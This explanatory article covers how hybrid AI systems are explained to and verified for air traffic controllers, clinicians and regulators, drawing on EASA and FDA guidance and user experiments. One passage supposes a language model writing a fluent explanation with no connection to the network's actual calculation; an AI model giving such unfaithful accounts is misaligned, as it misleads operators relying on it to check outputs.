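# What operators and regulators need explained and verified in hybrid AI systems

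## Hybrid AI systems and who needs them explained

A hybrid AI system is one whose output depends on both a model fitted to data and a component that people wrote explicitly, such as rules, a solver, a physical model or a safety monitor. An air traffic tool might use a neural network to predict where aircraft will be in a few minutes and a written rule to decide whether they will come too close. A hospital might check a learned diagnostic model's suggestions against a list of drug interactions before a clinician sees them.

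Two groups need hybrid AI systems explained and checked. *Operators* are the air traffic controllers, pilots, plant operators and clinicians who use the output in their work, often with only seconds or minutes to decide. *Regulators* are the public bodies that approve, supervise or investigate a system, and the auditors who act for them. They usually have more time and ask different questions.

### The learned part and the symbolic part

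The *learned part* is the component, such as a neural network or a language model, whose behaviour comes from data. This behaviour is stored in numerical weights, often millions of them, which training adjusted until the outputs were good enough, so nobody wrote it down. A system that consists of only a learned model is a *purely statistical system*.

The *symbolic part* works on explicit statements: rules, constraints, equations or a knowledge base (a store of facts and general statements about a field). *Hybrid MKNF for Aeronautics Applications* (2026) describes how an aviation knowledge base can hold experts' knowledge in an ontology, which sets out concepts and the relations between them, and in if-then rules. The rules work under a "closed-world assumption", which means the system treats a statement as false unless it is known to be true.

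The word "hybrid" has other meanings in related fields. Control engineers call a system hybrid when it mixes continuous and discrete dynamics. In a room with a thermostat, for example, the temperature changes continuously while the heater switches on and off, and the system has no learned component. In Hybrid MKNF, "hybrid" refers to combining ontologies with rules, which are two kinds of symbolic knowledge.

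### An air traffic example

The following case is invented, and its numbers are illustrative. A network takes the recent tracks of two aircraft and predicts how far apart they will be when they pass. Its answer is 4.2 nautical miles horizontally, with a standard deviation of 0.8 miles, and 600 feet vertically, with a standard deviation of 400 feet. (The standard deviation indicates how far the true distance typically lies from the predicted one.)

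A written rule then classifies the prediction as a conflict if the horizontal distance is below 5 miles and the vertical distance is below 1,000 feet. Both conditions are required because enough distance in either direction keeps the aircraft apart. This prediction meets both, so it counts as a conflict.

A solver, a program that searches for an answer satisfying stated constraints, then looks for a change of course that restores the required distance. It proposes a turn, and a monitor checks it, for instance against other traffic nearby. The air traffic controller sees the result and decides whether to tell the pilot to turn.

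The rule and the solver can produce a *trace*, a record of the facts, rules and inferences that led to the conclusion. The rule's trace is that 4.2 is below 5 and 600 is below 1,000, so there is a conflict. The trace starts from the network's two predictions and doesn't show how the network made them. It also omits their uncertainty. Each limit is exactly one standard deviation above the predicted value, so a conflict is likely but not certain, yet the rule outputs only "yes".

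### Four ways of joining the parts

In the first arrangement, a learned model turns raw input (radar tracks, camera images, free text) into symbols, and a reasoner draws conclusions from them. In a self-driving car, a network labels a patch of pixels "pedestrian" and a rule requires the car to brake for pedestrians. The link between the symbol and the pixels is called its *grounding*. The reasoner receives only the label, so a wrong label passes into an otherwise correct inference. Training can hide this fault, because a learned grounding can be wrong but still yield correct final answers under the rules used in training. Such a grounding is called a *reasoning shortcut*.

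In the second arrangement, the learned model proposes answers and another program checks them. For example, a language model drafts a maintenance schedule, and a solver or rule engine rejects the draft if it breaks a written constraint. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Sometimes the answer comes with a *certificate*, which is evidence that lets a simple independent program check it. A regulator who trusts the checking program then doesn't need to trust the model that produced the answer. But the check covers only the written constraints, so a schedule can pass and still leave an airline without a spare engine when it needs one.

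A third design leaves the learned model in control and adds a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks inputs or proposed actions during operation and can block or replace an action. The learned model might steer or set the throttle, for example, and the monitor usually allows its choice. The monitor's rules explain any intervention, but when the monitor doesn't intervene, they explain only why the action was allowed, not why the model chose it.

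The fourth arrangement combines a learned model with a physical one. Equations of flight can supply a basic trajectory, for instance, while the learned model corrects for what the equations leave out, such as how a particular airline's pilots tend to climb. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, includes a case from this area, "AI-based augmented 4D trajectory prediction" for climb and descent rates, among the use cases in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. (The fourth dimension is time.)

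A network can also replace an explicit model entirely, usually because the original is too slow or too large. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a similar case. Its advice came from large lookup tables, which researchers compressed into neural networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes later work to verify that the compression preserved the structure of the advice. After such a replacement, the running system may contain no explicit part, but the engineers still have an explicit reference to compare the network's answers against, which most developers of purely statistical systems lack.

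Real systems mix these designs. In the air traffic example, a network feeds a rule and a monitor at the end checks the turn, although the turn comes from a solver rather than a learned controller. The example would also include the second design if the network suggested the turn and the solver only tested it, and the fourth if the network corrected the output of an aircraft performance model.

### How EASA divides AI techniques

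How EASA classifies an AI component affects which assurance guidance applies to it. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, adopted its classes from the draft of the EU's AI Act. They are machine learning (data-driven AI), logic- and knowledge-based AI (symbolic AI), and statistical approaches, for which an earlier EASA diagram gives Bayesian estimation as an example. Hybrid AI is any combination of these. Most applications EASA receives from industry use machine learning, but the agency observed that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based methods because of aviation's safety standards.

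*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from November 2025, presents a simpler version. It drops the separate statistical class and lists regression analysis and clustering as examples of machine learning. The logic- and knowledge-based class covers systems that solve problems "by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base", and its methods now include search and optimisation. The solver in the air traffic example searches for a turn, so it would probably count as logic- and knowledge-based AI under this version. The example is also close to a real use, since Waller lists conflict detection and resolution among the applications in air traffic management.

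*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the proposed third issue of the concept paper, reports how EASA distinguishes logic- and knowledge-based systems from ordinary programs with hand-written rules, which are easy to confuse with them. An ordinary program has every rule in its code, and an engineer can trace each result back to it, while a knowledge-based system has a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from the knowledge base.

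Suppose two programs both detect conflicts. In the first, a programmer wrote the line that compares the distances, and anyone who wonders why the alarm sounded can read that line. In the second, the knowledge base holds general statements about wake turbulence, closed airspace and climb performance, and the engine chains them together in an order that no programmer specified. Even if every statement is correct as its author meant it, a combination of them may produce a conclusion that nobody intended. The trace will show how the engine reached that conclusion, but reading the statements beforehand will not reveal every conclusion it might reach. These systems can therefore be easy to explain one output at a time but hard to verify as a whole, and assurance has to cover the correctness and completeness of the knowledge as well as the code.

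The distance rule in the example counts as ordinary software. EASA's "AI/ML constituent" includes both the software that contains a learned model and the "traditional" software before and after it, and existing guidance covers the traditional software. A network followed by one hand-coded comparison is therefore machine learning plus conventional software, and EASA would have no reason to call it hybrid AI. Many monitors and physical models would fall outside the term for the same reason. But EASA's term is wider than usual in that it includes large language models, even though a language model running alone is purely statistical.

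Guidance for hybrid systems is recent and unfinished. *Integrating Neurosymbolic AI in Advanced Air Mobility* (2025), a survey, reports that EASA added hybrid methods to its plans in 2023, with the second version of its AI roadmap. The 2024 concept paper still applies only to machine learning. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue for comment, which adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The agency's draft rules lag behind its guidance. They cover data-driven systems, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that knowledge-based and hybrid systems are to follow.

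### Explanation is not verification

*Verification* means checking that an output, a component or a whole system meets a stated requirement. *Explanation* means telling a particular person, for a particular task, why a system gave an output or how it generally behaves. People often ask for an explanation when they need verification, or for verification when they need an explanation.

The ACAS Xu networks show how much can be verified about a system without explaining it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers applied Reluplex, the first solver of its type built for deep neural networks, to early versions of these networks and proved ten properties about collision avoidance. Such a property typically has the form "for every input in this range, the output stays within that range". The proof covers even the inputs that no one tested, so it is a far stronger result than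 a long series of successful trials. But it does not explain why the network advised a pilot to turn left. Verification also has practical limits. A later comparison of verification tools for air-to-air collision avoidance found none that was both complete (able to settle every question of the kind it accepts) and able to handle large problems.

The trace in the air traffic example has the opposite gap, because it explains why the rule declared a conflict but does not verify the 4.2-mile figure. It is still a *faithful explanation* of the rule's conclusion, meaning that it describes what actually produced the output. A language model could write a fluent paragraph about converging courses and closing speeds that had no connection with the network's calculation, and a controller reading it could not tell.

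Still, explanation and verification help each other. *Interpretability requirements* (Ward), guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, notes that explanations of a model's decisions help engineers verify it and find the causes of its flaws. *Identifying the "Right" Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point. Conventional verification compares software with a complete description of what it should do, and writing that description is considered the hardest part of verifying a neural network. Explanations can partly make up for this difficulty by exposing regions of the input where the model does badly.

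Beaudouin and colleagues also distinguish *local* explanations, which cover one decision, from *global* explanations, which cover how the whole model works. A local explanation might be a "what if" display that shows the controller how the predicted distance would change if one aircraft slowed down. A global one might resemble a user's manual, covering the training data, known weaknesses and restrictions on use. They expected hybrid methods to ease the trade-off between a model's explainability and its performance. This forecast probably holds better for the symbolic part than for the learned one.

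### The operator's question and the regulator's

The controller needs to know whether to act now on the system's output for one pair of aircraft, and the answer loses its value once they have passed. EASA accounts for this by defining explainability as providing information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". A full account of the network's weights would meet almost none of these criteria for the controller.

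EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation authorities, warns that operators may over-trust or under-trust a system's outputs. *Over-reliance* is narrower than over-trust. It means accepting a wrong AI output when checking would have shown the error. If the controller could not have discovered in time that the 4.2-mile figure was wrong, accepting the turn was not over-reliance, and the remedy is to change the system's design rather than the controller's attitude.

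The regulator asks whether the system may be used and, if something goes wrong, what happened. To answer the first question, the applicant may present an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes an *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which a component is meant to work. For the air traffic network, this might be cruising aircraft in one region with full radar coverage. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, what the system should not be used for and whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones.

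EASA groups certification authorities and accident investigators with engineers, as people who want a very detailed view of the system's inner functioning, and separates them from end users. The grouping makes sense for level of detail, but authorities and investigators need explanations of different scope. An official deciding on approval mostly needs a global explanation, because the decision covers every flight the system will handle. An investigator needs a local one, as Ward points out, and is closer to the controller in that respect. After a near miss, the investigator wants to know why the network predicted 4.2 miles for these two aircraft at that minute, what the monitor checked, and what was on the controller's screen. The rule's trace contains none of these answers, and the first is hard to find unless someone kept the network's inputs and the exact version that was running.

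## What an operator needs to know before acting

An operator who receives an AI recommendation has to decide how much of the available time to spend examining it. An air traffic controller with two minutes before a predicted conflict can check the prediction against the radar picture, but each second spent checking leaves less time to turn an aircraft and less attention for other traffic. Explanations matter to operators mainly because they can make this examination quicker or better.

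### From noticing an output to acting on it

The operator first has to notice the output. During a busy period, an operator may not respond to an alert on a second screen. The system can also fail to raise an alert when it should, and an operator who is used to prompts may not look. Suppose the network in the air traffic example had predicted a horizontal distance of 5.3 nautical miles instead of 4.2. The rule would have found no conflict, so the controller would have seen neither an alert nor any explanation attached to it. Yet with a standard deviation of 0.8 miles and normally distributed errors, there would be about a 35% chance that the true distance was below 5 miles.

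The operator then judges whether the system is working within its limits. In a hybrid system, the network and the rules each have their own limits, and the system can be within one set but outside the other. If the network learned only from cruising aircraft under full radar coverage, its predictions for a climbing aircraft deserve less confidence. A rule that sets a minimum distance of 5 miles may suit one kind of airspace and not another.

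The operator next checks the recommendation itself against an independent source, because rereading the system's output would only repeat any error in it. The controller, for example, might project the two radar tracks forward by eye or ask a pilot whether the aircraft is about to change altitude.

Finally, the operator accepts, changes, rejects or escalates the recommendation. In air traffic control, the operator might escalate it to the room supervisor. EASA lists room supervisors, along with controllers, flight crew and maintenance engineers, as people who need explanations during operations. Changing a recommendation takes more knowledge than accepting it. If the solver proposes a turn of 20 degrees, the controller may prefer 10, but 20 may be the smallest turn that restores the required distance. The controller can't tell without knowing which constraint fixed the size of the turn.

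Operators sometimes reject a whole system. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes et al., 2026) draws on two projects that use AI to control heating, ventilation and lighting. Facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort in their buildings, and they have to explain failures to tenants or regulators. Flickering lights or temperature swings can damage their trust even after someone corrects the fault, and managers who don't trust a system disable it. These lessons come from project experience rather than measured results, but they suggest that assessing each decision separately would miss this loss of trust.

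### When checking pays

A simple calculation shows when an operator should check a recommendation. Let *p* be the probability that the output is wrong, *c* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong output, and *K* the cost of checking, in the same units as the loss. An operator who accepts the output unchecked has an expected loss of *pL*. An operator who checks pays *K* every time and still suffers the loss from errors that the check misses, so the expected total is *K* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*. Checking is the better choice when

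*p* × *c* × *L* > *K*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and acting on a wrong output costs $100. Checking reduces the expected loss from $5 to $1 per output, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than $4 per output.

Reading an explanation and gathering other information before acting takes time and draws the operator's attention from other tasks, and some options may disappear in the meantime. EASA calls the effort of reading an explanation "cognitive cost" and expects designers to weigh it against the amount of detail they provide.

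An explanation helps if it makes checking easier or more accurate. Suppose that checking an unexplained alert takes 10 units of effort, because the controller has to go through headings, speeds, altitudes and separation rules. If the display shows that the alert depends on one doubtful prediction, the controller can check only that prediction. This might take 3 units, which would make the check worthwhile. Greater accuracy alone could never justify 10 units of effort, because even a check that caught every error would be worth only 5 here.

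Information about the system's limits also helps, because it changes the operator's estimate of *p*. The 5% figure is an average over all outputs, and some conditions produce more errors than others. At a cost of 10, checking is worthwhile once the error probability exceeds 12.5%. If the system flags an aircraft type on which a quarter of its predictions are wrong, checking each of those predictions is worth 20. The operator can then skip most checks and still make the most valuable ones.

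A fluent but unfaithful explanation can make wrong outputs look right, so the operator catches fewer errors. If the share caught fell from 80% to 40%, the check would be worth only 2, too little to justify even the cheap check. Experiments are needed to establish whether explanations actually help or harm operators in these ways.

The model is crude. It assumes that catching an error avoids the whole loss, which is true only if the operator has a better alternative and enough time to carry it out. It leaves out cases where a check leads the operator to reject a correct output. It also assumes that the operator knows the error rate, which is unlikely with a new system.

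Even so, the model shows that over-reliance need not come from carelessness. When the cost of checking is 10, an operator who accepts every output does better on average than one who checks them all, despite sometimes over-relying on the system. Telling operators to be more careful would only make them check more than is worthwhile. The designer has to reduce the cost of checking or show which outputs are risky.

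### What EASA asks of an explanation

EASA's 2024 concept paper contains ten objectives for "operational explainability", numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. They are non-binding guidance for the applicant, usually the company seeking approval for a system. How much explanation a system needs depends on its role. A tool that only improves what the user sees, such as a better traffic display, needs no special explanations beyond existing design requirements. Explanations become necessary at Level 1B, where the system helps the user choose. The air traffic example fits there because the controller makes every decision, though EASA lists conflict detection and resolution one step higher, at Level 2A, where the system may also carry out some decisions or actions.

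Under EXP-10, the applicant is to work out what explanation is needed for each output relevant to the user's task. EXP-11 requires explanations to be presented in a clear and unambiguous form. Under EXP-12, an explanation is relevant if the person receiving it can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate, which is close to the checking model. A display that makes users feel better informed but doesn't help them judge the output would not meet EXP-12.

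EASA suggests six kinds of content for a relevant explanation. In the air traffic example they might be:

- The goal: restore the required distance between two aircraft.
- The historical background, meaning the assumptions and context of training: the network learned from cruising aircraft in one region.
- The usual way of reasoning: the system compares predicted distances with two limits. EASA accepts either the logic behind a result or the steps and the weight of each factor.
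- The context that the system considered: wind and nearby traffic, for instance.
- Strategic aspects: how the solver traded extra distance flown against a wider safety margin.
- The sources of the data: which radar supplied the tracks. EASA's own example is two pilots who need to know that they are both using the same weather source.

These six items are suggestions for what an explanation could contain. A controller who received all of them with every alert would soon stop reading them. Under EXP-13, the applicant should therefore set the level of detail according to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. A novice may need detail that an expert would find distracting. The explanation should be concise in an urgent situation and can be fuller in a quiet period.

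Trust is a questionable guide to how much detail an operator needs. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with little trust may want more before they accept its output. This plausibly describes what people ask for, but the users with the most trust are also the most likely to accept a wrong output without checking. Giving them less information would make it harder for them to check. The system's error rate in the current conditions would be a better guide.

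Under EXP-14, users should be able to adjust the level of detail where the system allows customisation. The designer can also set a default, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits fixed in advance.

Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is valid, but EASA suggests no way to demonstrate this. In a hybrid system, this is harder for some parts than for others. An engineer can rerun the distance rule on the same two numbers and confirm that the displayed reason produced the alert, but there is no equally simple test for an explanation of why the network predicted 4.2 miles.

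The last two objectives deal with operating limits. EXP-18 covers monitoring whether inputs stay within the operational design domain and whether the system's confidence is as high as expected. The user's training and instructions should include procedures for responding to the results. Under EXP-19, users should be told about unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them. The two objectives belong together because a warning that the network has left its domain is of little use to a controller who has no procedure for working without it.

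Such a warning will probably reduce the user's trust, as it should. EASA makes the same point about explanations that report a malfunction. It treats explainability as only one of several influences on trust, along with experience with the system, the system's reliability and the predictability of its decisions.

### When the explanation should arrive

Under EXP-15, the applicant should define when an explanation will be available, considering the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on operations. EXP-16 adds that users should be able to request an explanation or further detail.

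Operators can receive some of the explanation before the operation begins. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for knowledge that users gain in training and later use to interpret the system's behaviour. A controller might learn, for example, that the network tends to underestimate how fast lightly loaded aircraft climb. When an alert involves such an aircraft, the controller already has a reason to doubt the vertical prediction, without needing the screen to provide one. In the checking model, training reduces the effort needed to check the system's output at the moment of decision.

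Latent explainability works differently for the two parts of a hybrid system. A controller can learn the distance rule exactly, and that knowledge stays correct until someone changes the rule. For the network, the controller learns only tendencies, which retraining may change without any visible sign. Operators would then be interpreting the new model with knowledge of the old one, so they may need further training when the learned part is updated.

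During the operation, EASA wants information to come before a decision or action that affects how the operation proceeds. In its example, a system can lower an aircraft's undercarriage, and the crew should know beforehand because this changes the aircraft's performance and a surprise could delay their reaction. Information about short-term tactical steps should generally come before the action, while information with long-term strategic effects can come during it.

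Other explanations can wait until afterwards. EASA writes that in a time-critical situation there will be "no need or benefit" for the user in getting an explanation in real time. This seems to conflict with EXP-13, which advises concise explanations when time is short. But EASA is listing explanations that can follow a decision or action, so the two passages can be read as covering different degrees of urgency. If a controller has two minutes left, a short explanation can still affect what they do, but if only ten seconds remain, reading it would use up the time needed to act. The controller then has to rely on training and on whatever assurance the system received before it entered service.

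The third issue of the concept paper, proposed in June 2026, may change these objectives. EASA announced that it would extend the guidance to more autonomous systems but did not mention revising EXP-10 to EXP-19. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposal's opening chapters still separate explanations for users from more technical ones. It is unclear from either source whether each objective keeps its wording. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA still called the third issue "proposed" in a paper for a September conference, so the 2024 objectives remain the latest finished version. EASA wrote them for machine learning, so applying them to rules and solvers involves some extrapolation.

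### The American rule for medical software

Whether US law treats clinical decision support software as a medical device depends partly on whether a health professional can check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from the definition of a medical device, and so from the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

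The current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, identify the required inputs, and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also give relevant information about the individual patient, including unknowns such as missing or corrupted data. The guidance is non-binding, and developers may satisfy the fourth criterion in other ways.

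Most of this resembles latent explainability, since a clinician can read it before seeing any patient. Information about the individual case is closer to EASA's idea of relevance. FDA adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to criteria in a practice guideline. Like EASA, it warns against information overload and wants the most useful information first.

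FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive task to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time for an independent review. It bases this on *automation bias*, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system didn't prompt them, and FDA holds that the bias increases when action is urgent. The only source it cites for this is a 2004 paper by Cummings from an aeronautics conference.

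FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of FDA slides (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), attributes the difference to the fourth criterion. A day is enough time to read an explanation, so FDA seems to be concerned with the urgency of the decision as well as the time available to review it. The law firm Covington notes in *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) that FDA has not answered earlier questions about when a decision counts as time-critical.

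FDA does not intend to regulate software that takes a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, for the radiologist to review. If the software also analyses the image to produce those findings, it remains a regulated device, even if it applies the same guideline rules. A hybrid system in which a learned model reads medical images and a reasoner applies rules to the result therefore can't use the exemption, however clear its trace may be.

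EASA similarly suggests that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their work may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit to rely on, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. This condition is stricter than FDA's because the verification has to take place, whereas FDA's criterion is met if the software is meant to make review possible. Software could meet FDA's criterion even if operators skip the review because it takes more effort than it is worth to them.

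### Both standards in the air traffic example

Suppose the air traffic system raises its alert two minutes before the aircraft pass. Under EASA's objectives, the controller should get a brief explanation before telling the pilot to turn, with more detail on request. The display could draw on the following information:

| Information | Value in the example | Origin | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
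| Rule applied | Conflict if below 5 miles and below 1,000 feet | Written by people | Confirm that it suits this airspace |
| Current positions and altitudes | Latest radar data | Measured | Compare with the radar screen |
| Horizontal distance when passing | 4.2 miles, standard deviation 0.8 | Estimated by the network | Project both tracks forward |
| Vertical distance when passing | 600 feet, standard deviation 400 | Estimated by the network | Ask whether either aircraft will change altitude |
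| Proposed turn | 20 degrees | Calculated by the solver from the estimates | Look for traffic or weather that the solver omitted |

The two estimates triggered the rule. If their errors are normally distributed and independent, each distance has about an 84% chance of being below its limit, and there is about a 71% chance that both are. In roughly three in ten alerts with these values, then, the aircraft would have passed at a safe distance anyway.

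If the controller has time for only one check in those two minutes, it should usually be of the turn rather than the prediction. Turning for a false alert usually wastes only a little fuel and time, but a turn that brings the aircraft too close to a third one could lead to an enormous loss. An explanation that describes the alert in detail but gives only the size of the turn would therefore leave out the information the controller needs most.

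FDA's rule doesn't apply to aviation, but a similar rule would almost certainly deny this system an exemption. If predicting a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is time-critical, so is predicting a conflict within two minutes. The radar tracks are also repeated measurements, much like the signal patterns that FDA's first criterion excludes. Without an exemption, the system could still be approved, but a regulator would have to assess it fully and could not assume that the controller would catch its mistakes.

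Suppose a single network replaces the whole system. It takes the radar tracks and outputs "turn right 20 degrees" with 90% confidence. Its developers could still explain a good deal by providing information such as the training data, similar past cases and the inputs that most affected the result. FDA's guidance explicitly allows for AI methods, and neither agency requires a symbolic part. But this network can't show which rule applied or which facts triggered it, because it didn't reach its answer by applying a rule. It also can't separate estimated facts from measured ones, since it goes straight from the tracks to the turn.

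A hybrid system can show all of these things, and its operators need them. Displaying the rule and the facts that triggered it meets FDA's request to show how the logic was applied to the case. Marking which facts are estimates meets its request for unknowns, and fits EASA's suggestion that users see the sources of the data. Designers can easily overlook this marking because the rule works without it. "4.2 is below 5" is correct arithmetic, and on a screen the 4.2 looks like a measurement. A controller might trust it more than the single network's 90%, although a network also produced the 4.2. If the display reads "estimated 4.2, standard deviation 0.8", the controller can see which part of the reasoning is uncertain.

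## Experiments on whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Only experiments can settle whether showing controllers which numbers are uncertain improves their decisions. In the usual design, some participants see an AI's answer, others see the same answer with an explanation, and researchers compare how often each group decides correctly. Most participants are members of the public doing short tasks on a screen, though some studies have tested clinicians and air traffic controllers.

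Explanations improve decisions in some experiments, make no difference in others and sometimes do harm. To account for these seemingly contradictory results, Fok and Weld (2023) propose in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They measure success by *complementary performance*, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This standard is demanding, but a weaker one can mislead. If the AI is more accurate than the person, anything that persuades the person to follow it will raise their score, even if they understand nothing.

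### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze in which an AI claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can only trust the claim or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the drawing works like a certificate, because the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

Even a poor AI can be useful if its explanations make its answers easy to check. Suppose a person labels 80% of images correctly and the AI only 10%, but the person can always tell from the explanation whether the AI is right. The person accepts the AI's correct 10% and labels the rest alone, so together they get 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% right.

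Most explanations in these experiments instead show which inputs most influenced the answer, for example by highlighting words in a film review. If the AI wrongly labels a review "positive" and highlights a phrase about wonderful special effects, the reason looks plausible, and the reader still has to read to the end to learn that the reviewer hated the film. The AI can also be right for a bad reason, and a person who notices this may reject the correct answer or, at best, have to start the task again. Highlighting can still work in other tasks. For example, a highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to verify an answer about where Einstein was born.

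Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 tasks from 25 papers. In all five tasks where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and the AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing. However, Fok and Weld made their own judgments about which explanations allowed verification, and made them after the results were known, so the table is more an illustration of the theory than a test of it.

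Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it can be verified. Suppose one program answers that a maze has a way out, and a second program then draws the path. The drawing would be an unfaithful account of how the first program reached its answer, but it would still prove that the maze has a way out. This argument applies to the operator but not to the investigator, who wants to know what the system did. Fok and Weld expect explanations to be more useful for debugging and audits than for individual decisions.

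Some answers are hard to verify however good the explanation is. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that has to identify the closest of three exits. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so they conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each. Similarly, the air traffic controller can check on the projected tracks that a turn of 20 degrees keeps the aircraft far enough apart, but not that a smaller turn would fail. Nobody can fully verify a prediction in advance if the outcome depends partly on chance, as the distance between two aircraft in two minutes' time does.

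### How explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies favouring explanations had used AI systems that were more accurate than the people they advised. In every case, the AI alone would have done better than people did with its help. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants, recruited online, judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

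All the participants who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone, and those who also saw highlighting were right 88% of the time. The difference between these two groups was not significant, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

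This average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In the checking model's terms, the explanations reduced the share of errors that people caught. On the book reviews, however, accuracy on the AI's mistakes rose by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people found most of those mistakes obvious and so learned to rely on the AI less.

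They also tried to use explanations as warnings by showing evidence for the second most likely answer as well as the first when the AI's confidence was low. Participants agreed with these low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, even when a human expert had chosen the evidence. Doubting an answer helps only if the person can find a better one. A controller who learns that the 4.2-mile estimate is uncertain needs a way to resolve the uncertainty, such as asking the pilot about a planned climb.

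### The effort of checking

According to the checking model, people will skip a check when the effort outweighs the benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the experiments, was right 80% of the time. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

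In the first experiment, some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. The path made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, which people could easily solve alone, and no clear difference in mazes of 25 by 25. In the hardest mazes, of 50 by 50, it reduced over-reliance by an estimated 1.74 (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), measured in the statistical model's units, not percentage points. The result fits the theory, since a drawn path saves the most effort where solving the maze is hardest, but it isn't independent support for Fok and Weld because this study is one of the five successes in their table.

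The second experiment replaced the drawn line with written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", which participants had to follow through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the line, and an exploratory analysis found the written directions no better than no explanation. Much like a solver's trace in a hybrid system, written directions give every step correctly and in order, but they don't help if following them is too much work. A controller may get equally little from a trace printed as text, while the same content drawn on the radar display could be useful.

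In a third experiment, the line turned blue after it had crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. But a program that can colour the line this way has already found the error, so it could have rejected the answer without asking anyone, as a symbolic checker in a hybrid system would. The operator is needed for errors that no written constraint catches, and those are harder for a program to highlight.

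Higher pay also reduced over-reliance in the fourth experiment, where 114 participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer. One suggestion in four was wrong, so perfect checking could add an average of at most 12.5 cents per maze at the higher rate and 0.25 cents at the lower. Over-reliance is therefore at least partly a response to effort and reward rather than a fixed habit.

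Whenever the simulated AI's answer was wrong, the path it displayed crossed a wall, so anyone who looked could see the error. Real systems lack this property. On an air traffic display, for example, a wrong estimate of 4.2 miles looks the same as a correct one.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states between April 2022 and January 2023. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

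The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six patients with predictions from an AI model. Three of these came from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The changes in accuracy from the unaided level, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, were:

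| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

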